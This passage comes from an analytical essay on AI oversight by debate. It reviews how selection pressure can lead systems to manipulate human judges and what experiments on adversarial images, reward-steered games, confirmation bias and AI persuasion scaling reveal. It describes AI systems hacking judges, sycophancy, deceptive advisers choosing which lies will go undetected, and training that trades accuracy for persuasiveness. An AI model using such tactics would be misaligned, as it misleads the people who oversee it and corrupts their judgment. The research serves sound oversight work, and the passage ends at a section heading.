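In the same exchange, Cohen said he would expect surprising things to happen under optimization pressure but not without it. He offered this only as a default assumption, to explain why he didn't expect a manipulated person to cause a catastrophe outside the room. But it suggests a more general objection to the capability band, which is that manipulation may depend on how hard a process selects for outputs that please a fixed judge. If so, a weak system under strong pressure would manipulate the judge, while a strong system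 under weak pressure might not.

Manipulation can take very little ability. Dai gave the example of someone in the sealed room who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The correct answer is yes, but if the system says so, the person will leave and the rewards will stop, so answering no earns more reward. A very simple system could learn to answer no by trial and error, without knowing anything about medicine or people.

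Selection pressure can outweigh capability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 100,000 of a weak system's messages would fool a judge, and the judge prefers those messages to honest ones. If someone generates a million messages and keeps the judge's favorite, it will almost certainly be one that fools the judge. A stronger system might produce such a message one time in 1,000, but someone who just takes its first message has only a 0.1% chance of getting one.

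Training can select for persuasive habits without anyone intending it. Linch uses the term "metastrategic" for persuasion that comes from dispositions shaped at a level above the system. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is an example. The system may have no plan to persuade anyone, but training has favoured the habit because people rewarded it.

Altman has described something similar on a larger scale. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he worried that AI models could take over the world by accident. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something without any intention to do so. He recalled a warning that nobody should think they are immune to propaganda, because "They just haven't found the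 right thing for you yet." The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. His experience offers some reassurance about a single teacher giving a single lecture, but it is less relevant to a process that tries millions of messages and keeps the ones that work.

This is an objection to *holding*. Developers who watch only a system's capability could take it out of the safe range without changing that capability, by training it for longer against the same judges. Limits on capability also look incomplete. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that in December 2026 Altman said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI models may become relative to people, so that people can still understand what is going on. Such a limit might well help people understand, but a model far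 below it could still have learned to mislead them, as some models trained on human ratings already have.

### Why capability still matters

The best reply is that capability affects how much pressure is safe. If a fraction *p* of a system's messages would fool the judge and someone picks the judge's favourite out of *n*, the chance of picking one that fools the judge is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance reaches 50% at about 70,000 messages for the weak system in the example and at about 700 for the stronger one. If a still more capable system fooled the judge with one message in ten, seven messages would be enough.

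So the band can survive in a slightly different form. At each level of capability, getting useful messages takes some minimum amount of selection, and beyond some maximum the winning messages are likely to be manipulative. There is a usable range if the minimum is below the maximum. This is close to Kosoy's original assumption. The objection does little to undermine the band's existence, but it means that a single number for capability isn't enough to locate the band.

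More capable systems also make pressure harder to measure. A system that reasons before answering can draft a hundred messages, predict how the judge will react to each, and show only the best one. Someone counting outputs would see one message and conclude that the pressure was weak. The count would also miss any selection during training. A strong system is under weak pressure only if neither its training nor its own reasoning has aimed it at the judge's approval, which probably excludes many of the systems people would want to use.

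Another possible reply is that the judge may improve with practice. Cohen expected a person who moderated many debates about AI safety to get better at dismissing bad reasoning, until correct reasoning became a good way to seem convincing. He also imagined a cancer researcher who asks the system for a research proposal, tests it in the laboratory, and comes back better able to judge the next one. Dai thought the person might instead have many exploitable weaknesses, and that the debates would turn into an exploration of them. He didn't see how to find out which would happen without a superintelligent system to test. With less capable systems, though, researchers who know the right answers should be able to check whether judges become harder to fool with experience.

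Changing the system after each failure is riskier. If developers find that a system has hacked its judge, they can block that method and try again until they get a useful answer. Dai argued that this makes success more likely but also raises the chance of eventually meeting a catastrophic hack. Cohen disagreed, because nothing in the process favours catastrophic hacks over harmless ones. He may be right, but the process does favour hacks that developers fail to notice, since those don't get blocked. Dai's safer alternative was to switch to an entirely different design after the first hack, which few developers would want to do if the system was otherwise working well.

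## How far human perception and judgment can be steered

Kosoy's case for the band assumes that messages which stop a judge from reasoning are hard to find, and Dai's objections put that in doubt. Nobody has run the decisive experiment on arguments, but researchers have looked for similar weaknesses in simpler settings, where they can count how often people's answers change. Most of these studies use pictures, some use simple games, and one recent experiment had people check an AI system's answers to hard questions.

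### How adversarial images work

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and gives a probability for each category on a list. An adversarial image is one altered to make the classifier give the wrong category. The attacker might start with a photograph of a cat and calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "dog". The attacker then adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats the process. The attacker limits the size of the change so that the photograph still looks like a cat to people, but the classifier may end up giving "dog" a probability close to 100%.

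The calculation requires the classifier's internal numbers, which nobody has for a human brain. But an image that fools one classifier often fools others, particularly if the attacker designed it to fool several at once. Researchers can therefore design images against a group of networks and see whether the effect carries over to people. An AI system trying to manipulate a judge might similarly have to practise on a model of the judge.

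### A small bias in people's choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried this with ten networks and 38 participants. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to say, for example, whether it showed a cat or a dog. The researchers had added a pattern to each picture that changed the pixels by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough to notice. Participants made more mistakes with these pictures than with ones where the same pattern was added upside down. The upside-down pattern is just as noisy, so noise alone can't explain the difference.

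In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, after the researchers had altered the picture by up to 40 levels to shift the networks' classification towards "dog". Participants chose the targeted category more than half the time. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

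The altered pictures generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the brain may correct its first impression when it has time, or people may be just as vulnerable to other images that can't be found using these networks. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because a failed attack may just have been a weak one.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an experiment with the same design, the altered pictures raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The researchers then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. They altered one version of a photograph, perhaps of an omelette, towards "cat" and another version towards a different category, such as "truck". Participants saw the two versions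 side by side and picked the one that looked more like a cat.

When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels, participants picked the "cat" version on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that was not used to design the images picked it on 85.3%. Across changes of 2 to 16 levels, the average bias in three experiments of this kind was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, so the bias is unlikely to be due to chance.

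Earlier results of this kind were easier to doubt. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people's agreement with the networks fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for factors such as the choice of images and of possible answers. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features like colour. The omelette experiment deals with part of this criticism. Participants chose differently from the same pair of pictures when asked about trucks instead of cats, so they can't simply have been picking the more distorted one.

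A bias like this falls far short of control. People don't mistake the omelette for a cat, and when participants had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. The faint pattern mattered only because the photograph itself gave no basis for answering the question. Similarly, a bias of a few points in a debate would matter most when the judge found the two sides about equally convincing.

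### Control over what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo got much larger effects with different networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). To "robustify" a network, researchers train it on adversarial images with the correct labels until tiny, meaningless changes to an image no longer cause errors. The changes that still cause errors tend to look meaningful to people too.

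The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. The researchers changed each picture by at most 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, or around 20 levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value. Participants then chose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, participants reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

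This is a good deal of control over what people see in a brief glimpse. Looking for longer made little difference up to 800 milliseconds, the longest time in the experiment. But the participants may not have been wrong. If an altered photograph of a dog contains recognisable parts of a cat, "cat" may be a fair description. Similarly, a system that searches for whatever changes a judge's mind will sometimes find a valid reason to change it.

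The results are a bigger problem for the idea that manipulation is hard to find. People still recognise a picture after a random change of the same size, so effective changes must be very rare. Yet the search found one for most pictures, and a single graphics processor could alter 100 pictures in under five minutes. Rarity protects people from a process that draws messages at random and keeps a high-scoring one, as a quantilizer does, but much less from training that can repeatedly make small adjustments calculated to raise the judge's score.

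### What an attacker has to know about people

Since changes of the same size had very different effects, the attacker's model of the viewer seems to matter more than the size of the change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied how much it helps to model a particular person. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5, and collected answers from 246 people. Adjusting their networks to people in general improved predictions of the answers by about 20 points, and adjusting them further to an individual added about 5.

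Next, the researchers had 18 people judge 500 digits each, built a model of each person, and generated new digits meant to divide pairs of participants in a chosen way, so that, for example, one would read a 3 and the other a 5. Pairs split between the two intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than with the original set. When they split, they did so in the intended direction about 12 points more often. A few hundred answers from one person gave the researchers some extra influence, but knowing about people in general was more useful, at least for predicting answers.

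In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in the brain. They recorded from several sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, fitted a model to the recordings overnight, and the next day showed the monkeys pictures with nearly imperceptible changes. One site had produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for ordinary pictures, but averaged 514 for pictures the researchers had altered to excite it. Activity at the other sites changed little.

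This experiment concerned neurons rather than decisions, but it is relevant to Dai's comparison with a buffer overflow, which can work whatever the rest of the message contains. The model predicted that no single change would have the desired effect on every picture, so the researchers designed a new one for each. The real effects were weaker than predicted. If arguments work similarly, which nobody has shown, an attacker couldn't find one sentence that works in every debate.

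An attacker's model of people may also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four classifiers made robust to adversarial attacks to generate 1,008 images. On each image, two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label it a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

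None of the four classifiers was a good model of human vision. Two classifiers that disagree about an image can't both match what people see, but a good model still could. On the images that targeted it, each classifier matched participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The majority view of the other participants matched a participant's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers did no better when participants said they were certain. Another 17 classifiers that weren't used to make the images did better, but they agreed with people only 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

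Searching hard against a stand-in for people therefore tends to find the stand-in's own quirks. This gives people some protection, because a system that practises only on a model of them may learn tricks that don't work on them. A system that trains on real people's verdicts doesn't need a stand-in, so this protection doesn't apply. The same quirks are a problem for experiments that use AI models as judges, because a model may fall for tricks that wouldn't fool people and resist ones that would.

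### Steering choices by controlling what people learn

A judge has to weigh evidence as well as perceive it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI system to steer people's choices in a simple game. Before each turn, the system decides whether each of two squares will give a reward. The player then picks the left or right square and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. The system tries to make the player prefer one square, say the left, but it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

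Training the system directly on people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers trained it against a network that predicts a player's next choice. They built the network from the recorded choices of 484 people. They then tested the system on 157 other people, who picked the target square 70% of the time even though both squares had the same number of rewards. The network had picked it 76.4% of the time, so most of the system's ability to steer choices carried over to people.

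It worked by placing the left square's rewards on turns when the player was likely to pick left, and the right square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick right. The player therefore rarely got a reward from the right square.

The system wins by controlling which facts the player finds out, without bypassing the player's reasoning. Someone who has mostly seen the left square rewarded has a decent reason to pick it. The consultant who argued for Alaska won in much the same way, by leaving out the expedited passport. An opponent who could point out the rewards the player missed on the right square would probably have defeated the strategy. The 20-point effect is therefore strong evidence that selective facts can steer people who have no other source of information, but much weaker evidence of hidden flaws in the mind.

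Dezfouli and colleagues also steered participants in a task that involved holding back a response and in a game of investing play money. According to Create Digital, an engineering magazine, the system in the investment game learned how to get participants to give it more money. The same method can serve better ends, since another version of the system aimed for a fair outcome.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to check whether a system is using rewards to steer people covertly. They model players with very small networks, which are easier to interpret. In a game with two squares, the only significant change they reported was in how the modelled players responded to turns without a reward. This kind of steering may leave a recognisable pattern, at least in a game this simple.

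### Confidence in wrong answers

The experiment closest to oversight didn't involve an adversary. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translating Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants rated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4 and rated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final rating. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right 75% of the time.

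Half of the participants also got a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. The questions didn't help. Participants who got them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, about as often as if they had accepted every answer the model gave. Part of the problem was the quality of the questions. When the model's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

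When the model was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and on average their confidence rose further after they did their research. One participant found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't, would have a similar effect. Belief bias affects how people judge arguments more directly, because it leads them to accept bad reasoning when they find the conclusion believable. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would show that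 dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too. In a debate, belief bias would help whichever side had the more plausible answer.

Some of the participants' growing confidence was reasonable, because if a model is usually right, finding nothing against its answer in 20 minutes of research is weak evidence that the answer is correct. But this doesn't explain why confidence rose on average across the wrong answers. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. On the log-odds scale the researchers used to measure confidence, a careful person should gain about 0.3 after finding no contradiction and lose about 1.8 after finding one. Across all the wrong answers, the average is a loss of about 0.3. Any other realistic figures would also give an average loss. The rise therefore suggests a bias, unless participants were slow to take the model's good record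 into account.

The research was of some use, because participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues also caution that expert judges or stronger protocols might do better. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who could question a model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

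### Deferring to the model

Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier result that seemed encouraging for oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reexamined the conversations about MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, they found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they asked the model nothing. Many participants may simply have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

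An example with invented numbers shows how this strategy could beat both the person and the model. Suppose each question has four options, the person knows the answer to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person would score 55% by guessing the rest, but 82% by accepting the model's answers to them, without catching any of its mistakes. If the model answered all of those remaining questions wrongly, the score would fall to 40%.

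The evidence that people did this is indirect. Long conversations might only be a sign of hard questions. Conversation length also had no link to accuracy on QuALITY, a reading test in which participants had five minutes for a story too long to finish. Deferring to the model probably doesn't explain the gains on that test.

Still, the possibility exposes a weakness in how the lower limit of the band is defined. A judge who does better after hearing the system's arguments may have understood them, or may have copied the answer. Copying is useful while the system is mostly right, but a judge who copies isn't supervising the system. A better test is whether the judge is right more often than someone who accepts everything the system says, and the participants in Recchia's main experiment failed it.

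### From pictures and games to arguments

A judge reading a debate should be harder to influence covertly than the participants in any of these experiments, because text gives an attacker less to change unnoticed. The pictures that Gaziv and colleagues used in 2023 each contain 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can shift any of them slightly without anyone noticing that particular shift. A 100-word argument has only 100 words to change, and the reader can see every one of them.

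Text still leaves plenty of room to search. If an argument has 20 sentences and each has ten natural wordings, the whole argument can be worded in 10²⁰ ways. Wording can also affect how much people trust a speaker. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions that non-experts can use features such as tone, confidence and crispness to judge whether an expert is trustworthy. These cues are useful as long as the expert isn't choosing them for their effect, but a system trained on verdicts would learn to produce whichever cues win.

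To test for this, experimenters could adapt the upside-down control by having someone reword a winning argument, keeping every claim and reason, and seeing whether it still wins. If it usually doesn't, the argument's success depended partly on its wording. AISI asks for similar experiments with people, on whether small changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol can drastically change the result.

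An attacker would also need a good model of the judge. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may already predict fairly well how people respond to text. Nobody knows whether language models are more like the ordinary networks, whose images hardly affected people, or the robustified ones.

Without such a model, the system has to learn from verdicts, and each debate produces only one. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 5,000 debates to detect that a trick raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, but only about 50 if the trick raises it to 70%. Training on human verdicts should therefore find strong tricks, if any exist, much sooner than weak ones.

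Giving judges more time sometimes protects them from being misled. It protected people from most of the pictures that Elsayed and colleagues flashed on a screen, but people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent 20 minutes on a question and still became more confident in wrong answers. Time probably helps most when judges can use it to find something that contradicts the system. Slower judges also produce fewer verdicts to train on, and AISI lists the best balance between time and number of verdicts as an open question.

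Pooling several judges' verdicts removes errors that differ from person to person, including any that an attacker causes by modelling one individual. But if the same faint bias gives each of 1,001 judges a 52% chance of picking the wrong answer, the majority will pick it about 90% of the time. People do share some biases, as Veerabadran and colleagues showed with images that influenced separate groups in the same way. A bias this small is likely to change the majority's answer only when the judges would otherwise be nearly evenly split. If it lowers each judge's chance of being right from 60% to 58%, the majority will still almost always be right.

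AISI also asks whether giving more weight to confident judges' verdicts would help. This could backfire if judges become more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, as they did in Recchia's experiment.

### Where this puts the upper limit

Suppose a judge picks the right side of a debate 70% of the time when both debaters rely on reasons. A liar then needs 20 points of influence from something other than reasons to reach the upper limit. The faint patterns that Veerabadran and colleagues added to photographs moved choices by only a few points. The system that Dezfouli and colleagues trained moved choices by about 20 points, but it controlled everything the players could learn and had no opponent. Effects in such different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a liar would have trouble overcoming a clear advantage for the truth in a short debate with a good opponent.

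The history of the image experiments is a reason not to be too confident about this. In 2018, the best attacks caused a small bias in people who had seen a picture for less than a tenth of a second. Five years later, researchers could usually make people report an animal the researchers had chosen, with changes to the picture that were no larger. In the meantime, the networks had become better models of human vision. If researchers measure an upper limit for judges by trying to manipulate them, the limit will apply only to the methods they have tried, and a better model of human readers could lower it quickly.

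The upper limit may already be close when a single AI advises a judge who can't check the subject. People grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they checked them, even though it is a 2023 model and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. GPT-4 was still below the limit, because people responded somewhat better to its right answers than to its wrong ones. But a deceptive system could lie only on questions where 20 minutes of research would be unlikely to expose it. If it could tell which questions a judge would get wrong, it could mislead even a judge who is wrong on only a small fraction of them.

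Like the politician's AI adviser, such a system would need knowledge and a trusted record more than persuasive skill. On questions like these, the band for a single adviser may be very narrow or may not exist. An opponent who knows where to find the contradiction could widen the band, as long as the judge can recognise the contradiction once the opponent points it out.

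## How persuasion grows with model size and training

GPT-4 misled people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment without trying to. Other researchers have told AI models to be as persuasive as possible and measured how far they shift people's opinions. Their results help show how quickly a system might approach the upper limit of the capability band. Developers have a fair chance of anticipating that limit if persuasive skill grows slowly and steadily with model size, but size is a much less useful guide if a little extra training can increase that skill as much as making the model far larger.

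### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a model that argues for one side, while a control group doesn't, and everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the first group's average final rating minus the control group's. If the first group averages 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group is needed because answers may also change a little for other reasons, such as having already thought about the question.

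An average shift in opinion leaves out details that matter for oversight. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The difference matters because a judge has to pick a side, so only shifts large enough to change the verdict count. Policy opinions also can't be marked right or wrong, so the data don't distinguish a 10-point shift caused by good evidence from one caused by nonsense.

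### Persuasion and model size

The first large test suggested that increasing model size would soon stop making models more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages about ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, so a model that already does both would gain little from being larger.

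Those were single messages that participants couldn't reply to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, studied conversations instead, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. (Simon reports more than 42,000 people for the same study, perhaps because some took part more than once.) The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

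To measure the effect of size, the researchers compared 17 models by how much computation went into their initial training. The largest, Grok-3, used roughly 60,000 times as much as the smallest. On average, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points of persuasion, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

Models differ in more than size, because companies train them further in ways they don't disclose. The researchers therefore gave the openly available models identical conversational training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points. Among the companies' own models, it added only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so size wasn't a reliable guide to how persuasive they were.

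Two versions of GPT-4o were presumably the same size, but the one from August 2024 moved people by 8.62 points and the one from March 2025 by 11.76. The gap was slightly larger, at 3.50 points, when the two were compared directly. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok-3 (9.05), although Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute.

### What 100 times more compute would add

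The fitted line predicts a gain of about 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in compute, which is two tenfold increases. Hackenburg and colleagues put the best current models at 10.6 points, so a model trained with 100 times more compute would reach about 13.8. The interval around the slope gives a range from 12.7 to 14.9. Adding another 10 points through size alone would require about two million times more compute.

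If persuasion grew like this, developers wouldn't run into a sudden jump. But the prediction is weak because its slope comes largely from small models. With the slope for the companies' own models, the same increase in compute adds about 0.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 3.7.

The line could also flatten, because ratings stop at 100 and because, according to some theories Hackenburg and colleagues mention, there is a hard limit to how far anyone can be persuaded. Or it could steepen if a larger model could persuade people in a way that none of the smaller ones could, which a line fitted to the smaller models would not predict.

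The most serious problem with using compute to predict persuasiveness is that it poorly reflects the other changes developers make. The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the predicted gain from 100 times more compute.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to produce such gains deliberately. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuader generated at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

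Selecting replies this way added 2.32 points to the open models, about as much as the fitted line predicts for 29 times more compute. The small model Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much compute. The companies' models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too alike for selection to make much difference.

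This is good evidence for the objection that selection pressure can matter as much as capability. Choosing the best of 12 drafts is fairly mild pressure. The researchers think their gain is probably a lower bound, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions, so the reward model couldn't choose between strategies.

A smaller experiment got nearly opposite results for the two methods. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They started with text from conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise refused to write persuasively. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to favour the more persuasive argument in each of a set of pairs. They then had 835 people read texts about ten political issues, some from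 the model after each stage and some from other sources.

Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, and the final stage added only 0.03. Imitation may have helped here and not in the larger study because a model just trained on conspiracy websites probably argues badly and has more to learn from good examples. The estimate for the final stage is imprecise because each group had only about 167 people, and the true gain could be as high as about 0.2 standard deviations. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which suggests that people were hard to persuade in this setting.

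Oversight by argument would repeatedly train a system on verdicts from the people it has to convince. Neither study did this, so we can't infer from their results how persuasive such a system would become.

### The effect of instructions and personal information

Telling a model how to argue made nearly as much difference as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Some techniques from persuasion research did worse than the plain instruction to persuade, including appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's own views.

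Information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases details such as age, gender and political party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using the information added more than 1 point.

That is mildly encouraging for oversight, because a system that trains against a few judges could learn a lot about each of them. The experiments with ambiguous handwritten digits supported the same conclusion. But a system could learn much more from a judge's reactions to thousands of arguments than from a short list of personal details.

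### More claims and less accuracy

The models that persuaded people best were usually the ones that made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion, and for 75% among the companies' models.

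At first this looks like what oversight needs, because the most persuasive models gave people facts instead of flattering them. A model with web search also rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not.

However, accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model to choose replies made the open models more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation training raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them noticeably more persuasive.

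Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. It was 15.9 points, more than the fitted line predicts for 100 times more compute. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

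The errors may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A model that has to give 25 facts may use weaker ones once it runs out of good ones. Finding out whether honest persuaders still have an advantage would require tests that compare them with deceptive ones. But even if the errors are only a by-product, training on judges' verdicts would not remove them unless the judges noticed them.

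### AI systems against expert persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. The results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. The choice of model, the topic and the form of the exchange together seemed to account for most of this variation, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only 12 estimates.

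The average is also out of date. The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much better human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a person, without being told which. In the three experiments about UK policy issues, the models were told to focus on information.

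| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
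| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues on which they expected to argue best. The most persuasive debater could win £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which may have been due to chance.

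Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI models.

In the same study, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI model. Among opponents who talked to human persuaders, the figure was between 24% and 34%, depending on the group of persuaders.

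The fourth experiment measured donations. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. Linch thinks the study overstates this result, because a decision about a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

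Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters a good deal for politics but much less for oversight, where a judge normally gives a verdict right after reading the arguments.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

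The human experts matched the AI when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write shorter, slower replies. Normally the models wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, these models and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

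Linch describes the coaching and the limits together, but the experiment also included models without limits, so we can separate their effects. The tie was mostly due to the limits, which lowered the AI models' results by 4.2 points, while coaching raised the debaters' by about 1.

The limited models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought they had heard lies.

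This gives some experimental support to Irving and colleagues' idea of keeping debaters' statements short. Short statements give a persuader fewer chances to impress people with the number of claims, which is a more ordinary benefit than preventing a mind hack.

Limits like these don't make a model harmless. They cut the AI models' writing from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, but the persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. The models still moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as the coached debaters did.

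Judges would also lose information. Listeners rated the limited models about 12 points lower both for the strength of their arguments and for how much listeners had learned. Some of the 25 missing claims would probably have helped a judge reach the right answer. A tight length limit could therefore raise the bottom of the band as well as the top, because a system would need to be more capable to teach a judge anything in so few words. Researchers could look for the best length by running debates on questions with known answers and comparing judges' accuracy at different lengths.

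The experiment changed the length and speed of replies together, so its results don't show which mattered more. If people were persuaded because long replies arrived too fast for them to think of objections, a judge can read more slowly and keep all the information. But extra time may not help much if a large number of claims is persuasive in itself. An experiment with long, slow replies and short, instant ones could tell these explanations apart.

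A word limit also doesn't limit the search a system does before it writes. The models in this experiment were only told to be brief. A system trained under the same limit could consider a thousand facts and learn which 12 work best on the judge. The tie may not last, because it was measured on models from 2025 and 2026 that had no practice at persuading people in 50 words.

### Why AI persuasion is hard to see outside the laboratory

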